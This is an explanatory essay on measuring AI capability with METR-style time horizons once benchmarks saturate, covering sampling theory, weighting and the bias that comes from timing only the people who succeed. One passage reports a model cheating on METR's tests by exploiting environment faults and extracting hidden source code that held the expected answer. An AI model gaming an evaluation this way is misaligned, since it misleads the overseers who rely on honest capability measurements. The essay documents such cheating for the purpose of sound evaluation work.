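# Extending AI benchmarks beyond human ability by sampling tasks from a wider range of difficulty

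## How human-calibrated benchmarks work and why they run out of hard tasks

A benchmark is a set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. For most benchmarks, they report the percentage of tasks solved, which means little outside the benchmark. For a human-calibrated benchmark, they report results in terms of what people can do. The best-known example is the time horizon of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California. METR rates software tasks by how long skilled people need to complete them, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. This measurement requires tasks that the best systems still fail, and by 2026 METR had nearly run out of them.

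In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart. METR could say only that the model's 50% time horizon was at least 16 hours (95% interval: 8.5 to 55 hours). Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite were that long. METR's results tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has since carried the notice "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

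### From timed people to a trend

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person anywhere from about a second to about 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

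Skilled people then attempt the tasks against the clock. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 of these timed attempts, or human baselines, totalling 2,529 hours, from professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so one person's hour and another's four hours average to two hours. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and the mean excludes the failures. The researchers had no baselines for 21 tasks, so they estimated those times themselves.

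The people who set these times were new to each task. When Kwa and colleagues compared groups on a small set of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A two-hour task in the suite is therefore closer to two hours of work by a new hire than by an expert on a familiar project.

Next, AI systems attempt the same tasks. Each system is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. The original study used about eight runs per task, and METR now uses six. Every run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, the researchers set the threshold for success at human performance.

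For each system they then fit a success curve, which gives the probability of success p on a task as a function of its human time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half, whatever the value of b. Suppose a system has a horizon of 60 minutes and a steepness of 0.6. On a 15-minute task, t/h is 0.25, and 0.25 to the power 0.6 is about 0.44, so p is 1/1.44, or about 70%. On a four-hour task, t/h is 4, and 4 to the power 0.6 is about 2.3, so p is about 30%. The curve is symmetrical in ratios, so dividing or multiplying the task length by four, starting from the horizon, moves p equally far from 50%.

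A low b means success declines gradually. With b at 0.6, the same system reaches 80% success only on tasks of about six minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. This corresponds to a b of roughly 0.8 to 1, so real systems have somewhat steeper curves than the example.

The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people predicts its difficulty for an AI system on average, but tasks of similar length still vary a good deal in how hard they are for the system.

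The last step is to plot each system's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240, over a span that runs from GPT-2 at two seconds to o3 at 110 minutes. They trust the slope more than any single horizon, because a suite whose two-hour tasks happen to be easy for AI systems raises the estimates for all systems together. But the errors move together only when the systems' horizons depend on the same part of the suite and that part has enough tasks. The newest systems' horizons depend on the hardest part, which has few tasks.

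### Why the 50% point needs failures as well as successes

The formula has two unknowns, h and b, and both must be estimated from the data. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take four hours, and a system solves 90% of the one-hour tasks and 80% of the four-hour tasks. The curve through those two points crosses 50% at about 43 hours, more than ten times the length of the longest task. An error of four percentage points in the four-hour result, which a handful of runs could easily cause, would move the crossing to 18 hours (at 76%) or 285 hours (at 84%).

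Adding 64-hour tasks makes the estimate less sensitive to error. If the system solves 80% of the four-hour tasks and 44% of the 64-hour tasks, the 50% crossing is again at about 43 hours, but an error of four percentage points in the 64-hour result moves it only to between 34 and 55 hours. The harder tasks help because the system fails more than half of them, so the crossing can be interpolated between measured results rather than extrapolated beyond them.

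If a system solves every task, no finite horizon fits best, because a larger h always improves the fit. Only regularisation, a penalty on extreme parameter values, keeps the estimate finite, so the estimate depends on the penalty the analyst chooses. This dependence has already appeared in a mild form. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in the regularisation had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones.

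Extrapolation also depends on the formula's assumption that difficulty for an AI system rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed that assumption and found a stretch of the range where the line is nearly flat. The data can reveal such a bend only up to the length of the longest tasks.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems fail too few of its tasks for it to measure their ability. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) uses MMLU, a general knowledge test from 2020, as the typical example. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Since 2024, the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, close to the highest possible score, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Saturation looks different when a benchmark reports a time horizon, which has no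 maximum value, so the estimate keeps rising while the interval around it widens.

METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a wide margin of error. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the number literally because the suite has few very long tasks and the human times for those tasks are more often guesses. Joel Becker, also of METR, told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change an estimate of about 14.5 hours to eight or 20 hours.

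The interval for Mythos Preview is narrower than that, but its upper end is still 6.5 times its lower end, or 2.7 doublings. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days when they used only models from 2024. At that pace, the interval covers more than a year of progress. METR could tell that the model was very capable, but not whether it was ahead of or behind the trend.

The shortage of hard tasks returned soon after METR's last attempt to relieve it. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in Time Horizon 1.1. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already described the enlarged suite as "now nearly saturated".

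### Three ways to extend a suite

The most direct remedy is to add longer tasks that people can still finish. Lee suggests tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours, and thinks they would keep the benchmark useful for at least a couple more years. Human times would keep their meaning because they would still come from people doing the tasks. But METR pays its baseliners at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more, and a usable average requires several successful attempts. Lee also doubts METR could find experienced programmers willing to take weeks away from their jobs.

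The task must also be one piece of work. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. It looks for tasks more like debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes the next fault, and these take a long time both to write and to time.

If progress stays fast, longer tasks would also stay useful for less time than Lee hopes. Going from a 12-hour horizon to a 160-hour one takes 3.7 doublings, or about 25 months at 207 days per doubling and less than 18 months at 143 days. The suite would become unreliable before then, because measuring a 160-hour horizon precisely requires tasks well above 160 hours.

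A suite can instead include harder tasks that few or no people finish, such as unsolved problems in mathematics. A long task is not necessarily hard in this sense. Moving a large program to a new language may take a team months, but almost any competent team would finish, whereas a research problem may defeat most of the people who try it, however long they have. Some tasks are beyond what any person can do, so a suite that includes them can go much longer before AI systems solve everything in it. But if nobody completes a task, there are no successful times to average, and the benchmark must rely on estimated times or on latent difficulty. Statisticians infer latent difficulty from the pattern of who succeeds and who fails, and it has no natural unit such as hours.

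Benchmark developers have mostly responded to saturation by replacing old tasks with new ones. After models saturated MMLU, the field adopted Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions released in early 2025. The best model at release scored 13.4% on it, while GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% on MMLU the same year. These scores don't measure how much harder the newer test is, or how much progress separates a model that does well on MMLU from one that does well on Humanity's Last Exam. Replacing tasks can also bias the choice of new ones. Kwa and colleagues point out that the questions in Humanity's Last Exam were filtered to keep those that the best language models of the day got wrong, which distorts any comparison between models and people.

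### What widening the range means

Widening the range means keeping the existing tasks and adding harder ones, including tasks that few or no people can complete. Under the proposal, the benchmark's makers first define a target population, which is all the tasks the results are meant to cover, including some harder than those in the current suite. They then draw new tasks from that population, without selecting for tasks that current systems fail. They test newer systems, and older ones that are still available, on the combined suite. Finally, they place every task on a single difficulty scale, so that one curve per system covers both the old and new tasks.

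Keeping the old tasks in the suite makes it possible to compare models across time. GPT-2 has a measurable horizon only because the suite contains tasks of a few seconds, and Lee can say that GPT-5 handles tasks 5,400 times longer only because both models have results on one scale. The old tasks also have measured human times, which tie the lower part of the scale to work people recognise. The new tasks are hard enough that the best systems fail some of them, and those failures are needed to estimate the difficulty at which these systems succeed 50% of the time. The combined suite should also include longer tasks that people can finish. Though few, these are important because they connect the part of the scale with measured human times to the part that people cannot time.

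Keeping old tasks can distort the estimated horizon if some of them are scored wrongly. For a system with a horizon of 100 hours and a steepness of 0.6, the formula predicts failure on about one in 190 one-minute tasks. If one in twenty of those tasks has a faulty scoring program, the system will seem to fail ten times as often as the formula predicts. The fit can account for the extra failures only by flattening the whole curve, which also shifts the horizon. Widening the range of difficulty therefore requires checking the easy tasks more carefully than was necessary when systems were weaker, and fixing or removing the broken ones.

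METR has lately moved in this direction. It published no further horizons for some months after May 2026, and in mid-August the latest addition to its tracker was still Mythos Preview. In June METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the existing suite, but the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating. The model had exploited faults in the test environment, in one case extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and METR detected such cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In September METR (2026) based the capability testing in its preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

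On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the new plot adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some capabilities continue to grow exponentially. This is a step towards a wider range of difficulty, though the long human times are estimates. METR also added open-ended tasks graded by its own researchers, such as designing new evaluations for AI systems. The researchers judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although the newest models had risen from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

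## Sampling theory: which tasks should be eligible, and how to draw them

The choice of which harder tasks to add to a suite affects the result. Two teams could each add 50 well-made tasks of about 100 hours, one team from compiler development and the other from security research, and get different horizons for the same AI system. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they choose whom to interview, and they have rules for drawing a small sample that represents a large population. These rules also work for benchmarks when people can do the tasks, but for tasks beyond human ability they require information that nobody has.

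### Benchmarks as surveys

A survey starts from its target population. For the time horizon, this is roughly the self-contained, well-specified tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that METR describes on its tracker. The choice of population can matter more than any sampling error. Thomas Kwa wrote for METR in January 2026 that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) borrows a rule from clinical trials and asks evaluators to define exactly what they want to estimate. It shows that common evaluation methods can rank models in the wrong order with high probability, even when the real differences are large.

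The sampling frame is the list or procedure that statisticians draw a sample from, and it rarely matches the population. For example, a list of closed issues in public code repositories omits private code and every issue that nobody managed to close. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports a survey whose frame included only people aware of using AI, so its results describe AI users, not adults in general. Reweighting the answers to match the age and education of all adults would have added bias, because the sample included no non-users.

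Each task on the frame has a selection probability, its chance of entering the suite, which can differ from task to task. In stratified sampling, evaluators divide the frame into groups, or strata, and draw from each one separately, so that rare kinds of task are sure to appear. Suppose a frame has 900 short tasks and 100 long ones, and the evaluators draw 50 of each. A short task then has a 1 in 18 chance of selection and a long task a 1 in 2 chance. If an AI system solves 45 of the short tasks and 10 of the long ones, its raw score is 55%, but this gives long tasks too much weight because they make up half the sample and only a tenth of the frame. To estimate the score on the whole frame, the evaluators weight each result by the inverse of the task's selection probability, 18 for a short task and 2 for a long one. The estimate is (45 × 18 + 10 × 2) / 1,000, or 83%.

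Statisticians call this the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. In general form it is

estimate = (1/N) × Σ (y / π)

where N is the number of tasks on the frame, y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, π is the task's selection probability, and the sum runs over the tasks in the sample. Over repeated draws the estimate is right on average for any set of probabilities, provided that the evaluators know each one and none is zero. A task outside the frame has a probability of zero, and no weight can bring it back.

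In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) recommend sampling with known probabilities for AI evaluation and show what goes wrong without it. They used a dataset of conversations in which people had rated every response from a language model, so they knew the true average rating. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then analysed these samples as if they were random. The error did not go away as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time. Enlarging a task suite built by a skewed procedure causes the same problem, because the intervals narrow without the bias being removed.

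A time horizon depends less on the mixture of task lengths than a percentage score does. Doubling the number of one-hour tasks does not move the success curve, provided that the curve has the right shape and the new tasks resemble the old ones. Changing the kind of task at a given length does move it. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay on the original suite, reports that only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours. Six of these took more than two hours, and most of those six came from cybersecurity contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks and none of the two-to-four-hour ones. The essay suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about training the model on cybersecurity. If so, the model's horizon of just under an hour partly reflected the concentration of cybersecurity tasks in the two-to-four-hour range.

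### Where nobody can count the tasks

Evaluators could in principle find out how common different tasks are in the work people do, such as how many one-hour and eight-hour tasks a software firm completes in a year and what share of them are debugging. No such records exist for tasks that nobody can do. Counting possible tasks doesn't help either, because there are infinitely many. Each large number gives a different factoring problem, so a population of "all hard problems" could consist almost entirely of factoring, or of any other kind of problem with endless variants. Tasks beyond human ability therefore have no natural frequencies, and evaluators have to choose them.

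The success curve makes this problem less serious because it doesn't require knowing how common 10,000-hour tasks are relative to one-hour tasks. It still requires deciding what a typical 10,000-hour task looks like.

Which tasks should be eligible is unsettled even for tasks short enough for people to complete. Kwa concedes that the distribution behind METR's suite is "not super well-defined", and that different reasonable ways of extending it could give quite different trends. His example is that METR's tasks are all self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves collaboration. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI system can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the job entirely alone. Kwa sees no right answer as to which it means, because no task in the suite involves repeated exchanges with a person.

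### Four possible frames

Evaluators could take harder tasks from work that people perform, from problems that people have stated, from a program that generates tasks, or from experts' wishes. Each source would bias the top of the scale differently.

Work that people perform has real frequencies and human completion times, which makes it the best sampling frame for the lower part of the difficulty range, but it includes no tasks beyond human ability. METR's original suite had this limit by design, since it included only tasks that a person had already completed. METR also dropped 5 of its 71 shortest tasks because more than one of the people it timed had failed them. The longest tasks are biased in another way. People abandon projects that prove too hard and start few that look hopeless, so the 1,000-hour projects in a firm's records are mostly large rather than difficult. An AI system that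 could work for weeks without losing track, but was no better than an ordinary programmer at any single step, might do very well on them. Its time horizon would therefore be a poor measure of its ability to solve problems that require a new idea.

Lists of problems that people have stated, whether or not anyone has solved them, extend beyond human ability, and some benchmarks of unsolved mathematics already draw on them. But people tend to write down problems that are short to state and interesting to their own field, so mathematics would be heavily overrepresented and messy engineering would barely appear. A list of problems that are still open also excludes every problem that people have solved. People therefore score 0% on it by construction, and a single success by an AI system looks superhuman, even if the system would have failed many of the solved problems. Using the list as it stood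 on some past date, such as every problem posed at a workshop in 2005, avoids this by including those that people have since solved. However, the solved problems now have published solutions, which AI systems may have seen in training.

A program can also generate tasks with an adjustable difficulty setting, such as scheduling puzzles with more and more constraints. The evaluators then know every selection probability exactly, have an unlimited supply of tasks, and can raise the difficulty beyond what any person could manage. But even a thousand puzzles from one generator test only one skill. Difficulty for people may also be a poor guide to difficulty for machines. A comment under *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of multiplication on a pocket calculator. Longer numbers take a person longer, but the calculator gets every product right until the result no longer fits on its display.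 Similarly, an AI system that works out a general method could suddenly go from failing all the large puzzles to solving all of them, and a trend fitted to such tasks would show a leap that is no evidence of improvement at other work.

The fourth option is to ask experts which tasks would be worth doing if they were possible. This comes closest to what most people want to know about very capable AI, and it can include work that nobody has put in a problem list, such as redesigning a large operating system to remove a whole class of security faults. But experts name what they can imagine, in the fields they know. Many will name tasks that seem just out of reach, and some will name impossible ones. They also follow AI news, so their suggestions may depend on what current systems fail at. Evaluators can limit these problems by asking many experts from different fields, keeping every task named,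 and drawing at random from the pooled list instead of choosing the best suggestions.

No single frame works over the whole range, so a wide suite will probably need at least two, for example recorded work for the lower part and stated problems plus experts' lists for the upper part. The frames should overlap so that evaluators can compare an AI system's results on tasks of similar difficulty from each. If both supply tasks that take people about 100 hours, and the system solves 60% of one set and 20% of the other, the curve will bend where the suite changes frames because the source of the tasks has changed. Without an overlap, nobody could tell such a bend from a real limit of the system. Reporting the strata separately also helps readers who have a different population in mind. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) treats this as a design choice between computing one pooled result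 for a mixture fixed in advance and keeping valid results for each stratum so that others can check and reweight them.

### Drawing the tasks

Evaluators should settle the sampling frame before they see any AI results. They should define the target population, draw up the list or procedure, and publish a dated record, so that they can't later drop a source because current systems do too well on it. METR did something similar for its shortest tasks, which were all written before any model attempted one. It has been less strict with the longer ones. When it enlarged the suite in January, METR said the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and attributed this to the lack of rigid selection criteria.

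Next, the evaluators divide difficulty into bands, using human time for tasks people can do and experts' estimates for harder ones. A factor of four is a sensible width for each band, such as 4 to 16 hours and 16 to 64 hours. At a steepness of 0.6, success falls from 50% to about 30% over that distance, so adjacent bands would give clearly different results. The measure used to define the bands has to predict success. Kwa notes that OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance programming jobs and a model's success on them, so bands based on price would have been equally difficult for the model. Success also depends on subject, as the cybersecurity tasks showed, so the evaluators should draw separately from each main subject within each band.

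The evaluators then draw a set number of tasks per band at random. Some will be unusable, perhaps because the data are confidential or because no one can score the result. The evaluators replace these with the next tasks in the random order, record the reason, and accept only reasons unrelated to AI results. These replacements tilt the suite towards tasks that a computer can score, and Kwa points out that AI companies train their models extensively on this kind of task. A suite limited to such tasks will tend to overstate how well AI systems do on other work. Publishing the record doesn't remove this bias, but it lets readers see how many tasks were lost this way.

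The number of tasks each band needs depends on the precision the evaluators want. If a system succeeds half the time, the standard error of its measured success rate (the typical error due to chance) is √(0.25/n) for n independent tasks. That is about 22 percentage points with 5 tasks, the number METR had at 16 hours or more for Mythos Preview, and about 7 points with 50. If the band at a system's horizon were the only evidence and the steepness were 0.6, an error of 22 points would make the horizon estimate wrong by a factor of about five, and an error of 7 points by a factor of 1.6. In practice, neighbouring bands also provide evidence, but the top band of a suite has a neighbour only below it.

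Running the same tasks more often helps much less than adding new ones. Suppose, in line with METR's results for GPT-5, that a system always solves a third of the tasks in a band, never solves another third, and has an even chance on the rest. With 5 tasks, going from one run each to six lowers the standard error from 22 points to about 19. Spreading the same 30 runs over 30 different tasks lowers it to 9. High success rates need still more tasks. Kwa estimates that measuring a horizon at 99% success would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. This is plausible because a system with a true success rate of 99% has a 5% chance of solving 300 tasks in a row, so even a perfect score would only just rule out a rate below 99%.

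All this is expensive. One of the study's authors wrote, in reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, that METR had spent over $150,000 on timing people and had made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. Evaluators can draw fewer tasks from costly bands, as long as they settle the numbers in advance. If results are equally variable in every band, the best number of tasks to draw from each band on a fixed budget is inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per task. For example, if 64-hour tasks cost 16 times as much as 4-hour tasks, evaluators should draw a quarter as many of them.

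The lower difficulty bands should stay in the sample because dropping them can make a forecast much less precise. To guard against models having seen the tasks in training, the *Notes* reran METR's analysis on only the 32 tasks that METR had marked as fully private, which excluded all the shortest tasks. The forecast for when AI systems would manage month-long tasks came out at mid-2039. METR's staff explained that having fewer tasks widened the error bars by a factor of about 2.3. None of the remaining tasks was easy enough for models older than GPT-4, so the trend covered only a third of its original period. This widened the error bars another threefold, to nearly seven times their original width. With the short tasks restored, the forecast moved to mid-2030, about half a year later than with the full suite.

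Finally, the evaluators add bands at the top by the same rule. They can decide in advance to draw tasks from the frame for the next band up once any system passes 50% in the highest band. AI results then determine when the suite grows but not which tasks go into it, whereas the usual way of finding harder tasks is to look for ones that AI systems fail.

### Choosing tasks because AI systems fail them

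Suppose there are 1,000 candidate tasks of similar length. System A solves 500 of them. System B solves 90% of the tasks that A solves and 50% of the tasks that A fails, so it solves 450 + 250 = 700 tasks, or 70%. The true gap is 20 percentage points. If the developers keep only the 500 tasks that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, so the gap grows to 50 points even though neither system has changed.

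The selection also makes both systems look weaker. With a steepness of 0.6, a success rate of 70% puts B's horizon at about four times the length of these tasks. On the selected tasks, B succeeds half the time, which puts its horizon at exactly their length, and A has no measurable horizon. The selection therefore overstates the progress from A to B, and it can also show progress where there is none. A system C that solved half of all the tasks, independently of which ones A solved, would be exactly as good as A overall but would beat it by 50% to 0% on the selected tasks.

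*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) made this kind of selection a rule. Contributors first tested each question on leading models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one got it right. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers. The exam now has 2,500 questions. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change details of the question, such as the number of answer choices.

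The four named models scored between 2.7% and 8% on the finished exam. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design". They attribute the scores above zero to chance, since a model may guess right on a question it got wrong before, and warn that small gains near zero are weak evidence of progress. Models that weren't used in the screening did about as badly. Grok 2 scored 3.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5% on the questions without images. But removing the questions that four models could answer lowers the scores of other models too, because models of the same generation tend to fail on the same questions. We can't tell how large this effect is without the removed questions.

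*KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark of questions with images, used an even stricter filter. Its developers began with 68,214 checked questions and ran four models on them in turn, removing the questions each one answered correctly. This left 3,466 questions, about one in 20. The original pool was a ready-made sampling frame, and a sample of the same size from it, stratified by exam level, could have supported estimates for the whole pool.

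METR's practice is milder. Kwa writes that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years. METR tries to make these tasks equally fair to people and models, but he accepts that selection bias remains possible. Leaving out tasks that models can already do lowers the scores of current systems, as in the example of A and B. METR's practice also leaves out tasks that models seem unlikely to do within two years, which are the ones on which progress will be slow. If the developers' forecasts are any good, next year's systems will therefore improve faster on the remaining tasks than on a random sample of tasks of the same length. Nobody has measured this effect on the time horizon, and it could be small, since a developer's guess about what models will manage is much less exact than a test run.

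One good reason to choose tasks this way is that a task every system passes can't distinguish between them, but still costs money to build and run. If the success curve has the form METR uses and its steepness is known, the information a task provides about a system's horizon is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the system's chance of success. A task with p at 50% provides about 25 times as much information as one with p at 99%, so a developer who can afford only 50 tasks has a strong reason to leave out those that the best systems almost always pass.

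But p(1 − p) is just as small when p is close to zero. A task that a system always fails gives as little information about that system as one it always passes, so screening doesn't help measure the models used for the screening. It can only help measure later models, if they solve some of the tasks. Screening also raises the share of faulty questions, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong, and the question stays in. Suppose 3% of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys, and a model solves 80% of the sound ones. It fails 194 sound questions and all 30 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 3% to 13%. Phan and colleagues knew that a question may stump models without testing any advanced knowledge, and they added two rounds of human review. However, reviewers did not have to verify a full solution if this would take more than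 five minutes, and after later audits the organisers still estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers.

*HLE-Verified* (2026) gives an idea of how much these faults matter. It checked every question in the exam, and only 668 passed the first stage as correct. It then repaired others and tested eight models on both versions. The models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. *KMMMU* verified the answers separately from the filtering, which addresses the faulty keys but not the exaggerated gap.

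Choosing tasks by earlier models' results also seems to work worst for new leading models, the case where it matters most for measuring the time horizon. Zhang and colleagues, cited by Kawano and colleagues, compared methods that pick a small, informative subset of a benchmark from other models' scores and predict the full score from it. When the model under test was more accurate than the models used for the prediction, as a new leading model always is, none of the methods consistently beat the average on a random subset.

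Developers can remove most of the easier tasks without biasing the comparison. With A and B, they could keep all 500 tasks that A failed and a random 50 of the 500 that it solved, giving each of those 50 a weight of 10. B would solve 250 of the failed tasks and about 45 of the others, so its estimated score would be (250 + 45 × 10) / 1,000, or 70%. A would score 50%, which gives the correct gap of 20 points. The suite would have 550 tasks instead of 1,000, and most of them would be hard. This works because every task had a known chance of selection above zero. It fails if the developers discard all the tasks that A solved or lose count of them, so the record of rejected candidates is as important as the suite. The weighted scores are somewhat noisier because each of the 50 sampled tasks represents ten. The developers should also score A on fresh runs, so that luck in the runs used to select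 tasks doesn't also affect its score.

### Weights that choose a population

METR doesn't draw its tasks with known probabilities, so it has no such weights to apply, but it does weight tasks by family. Its suite has about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks. In the fit, each task's weight is proportional to one over the square root of its family's size, according to METR's March note. A family of 20 therefore has a total weight of 20/√20, or about 4.5 times that of a task with no relatives. It would have 20 times the weight if every task counted equally, and the same weight if every family did.

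The choice of weights can change a result substantially. Suppose a system solves all 20 tasks in one family of crossword puzzles and fails five unrelated tasks of similar length. Its success rate is 80% if tasks count equally, 17% if families do, and 47% under METR's rule. Each rate is correct for a population in which crosswords make up that share of all work of that length.

METR's reason for the rule is sound, but it concerns only how much information a family of tasks provides, not how large a share of the population the family represents. Models tend to succeed or fail on the tasks in a family together, so 20 tasks from one family provide less information than 20 unrelated tasks. The standard error of 7 percentage points for 50 tasks assumed that they were independent. If the 50 came in ten families of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within families, they would provide only as much information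 as about 17 independent tasks, and the standard error would be 12 points. But the size of a family mostly reflects how easily its author could write variations, which has nothing to do with how common such work is. In a stratified design, the evaluators would decide each family's share when they defined the population, and correct for the correlation when they calculated the interval.

For its intervals, METR resamples the families at random, then the tasks within them, then the runs. The March note names the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction, and treats the intervals as covering it. The intervals cover chance variation, as if METR had picked its families at random from a larger collection, but they can't cover a consistent bias toward certain kinds of task, because every resampled suite has the same bias. A check in the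 same note shows how much the kind of task can matter. When METR left out the 34 publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the drop came from one group of five machine learning tasks that reward optimisation, which Opus 4.6 is particularly good at.

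## Human trials: how to rate tasks that most people fail

Once evaluators have sampled their tasks, they need to know how long each one takes a human. METR averages the times of the people who succeed, which works well when almost everyone succeeds. But about half the attempts at its longer tasks failed, and it has no timed successes for most of its longest tasks. People will fail more often as the range of difficulty widens, so evaluators need a way to learn from failed attempts.

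### Who took part and why they failed

METR's baseliners work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Kwa and colleagues gave them the same computing environment as the AI systems and recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR paid for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners. For tasks of under a minute, METR's own staff used a web application that stopped timing when they answered. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts.

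Many of the failures on the longer tasks are weak evidence of how hard those tasks are. Some people lacked the expertise a task needed, and others gave up for no clear reason, perhaps from boredom or an interruption. The pay scheme encouraged people who were stuck to guess or give up, since they could expect to earn more by starting another task. Kwa and colleagues left the failures out of the averages partly because such reasons don't apply to AI systems, and partly because using them would have required enough attempts on each task to estimate how the chance of success rises with time, which would have been hard to collect.

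People give up early on other benchmarks too. For *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of small interactive puzzles, 486 members of the public made 2,893 attempts. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes and the median successful one 8.1 minutes. Many of these people probably quit, because failed attempts would have been longer than successful ones if most failures had come from running out of time.

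A strict time limit can make tasks seem beyond human ability when people could complete them with more time. The reference answers in *VeriWeb* (2025), a benchmark of long web searches, all come from people who worked without a limit. When five other people had 12 minutes per task, about as long as AI agents typically take, they completed none of the sampled tasks.

Measured human times are scarcest for the longest tasks in METR's suite. METR has them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with 6 of 14 in the earlier suite. These five may well be the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, in which case their times are not true completion times. On RE-Bench, people worked for about eight hours and METR recorded the score they reached. METR counts each of these tasks as eight hours long, and an AI system succeeds if it matches the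 people's average score. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or the times of test runs done to check the task.

### What averaging only the successes does

Suppose everyone could finish a certain task given enough time, and half would finish within 20 hours. Suppose also that completion times are lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.78. METR found this spread among successful attempts at the same task. About two thirds of people would then need between 9 and 44 hours.

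If every attempt is stopped at eight hours, only about 12% of people finish, because the natural logarithm of 8/20 is −0.92, which puts the limit 1.17 standard deviations below the median. The geometric mean of these fastest people's times is about 5.5 hours, so a benchmark that averages only successes would record this 20-hour task as a 5.5-hour one.

For a median m, a spread σ and a time limit c, the general formula is

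recorded time = m × exp(−σ × φ(z) / Φ(z)), where z = ln(c/m) / σ

Here Φ(z) is the share of people who finish and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. With a spread of 0.78 and a limit of eight hours, it gives these results:

| Median time without a limit | Share who finish within 8 hours | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 96% | 1.9 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.3 hours |
| 20 hours | 12% | 5.5 hours |
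| 40 hours | 2% | 6.0 hours |

The bias is negligible for short tasks but severe for long ones, because no recorded time can exceed the limit and all the hard tasks bunch together just below it. This would make rapid progress look like a plateau. For example, if an AI system's horizon rose from 8 hours to 40, or 2.3 doublings, the horizon calculated from recorded times would rise only from 4.3 hours to 6.0, or half a doubling.

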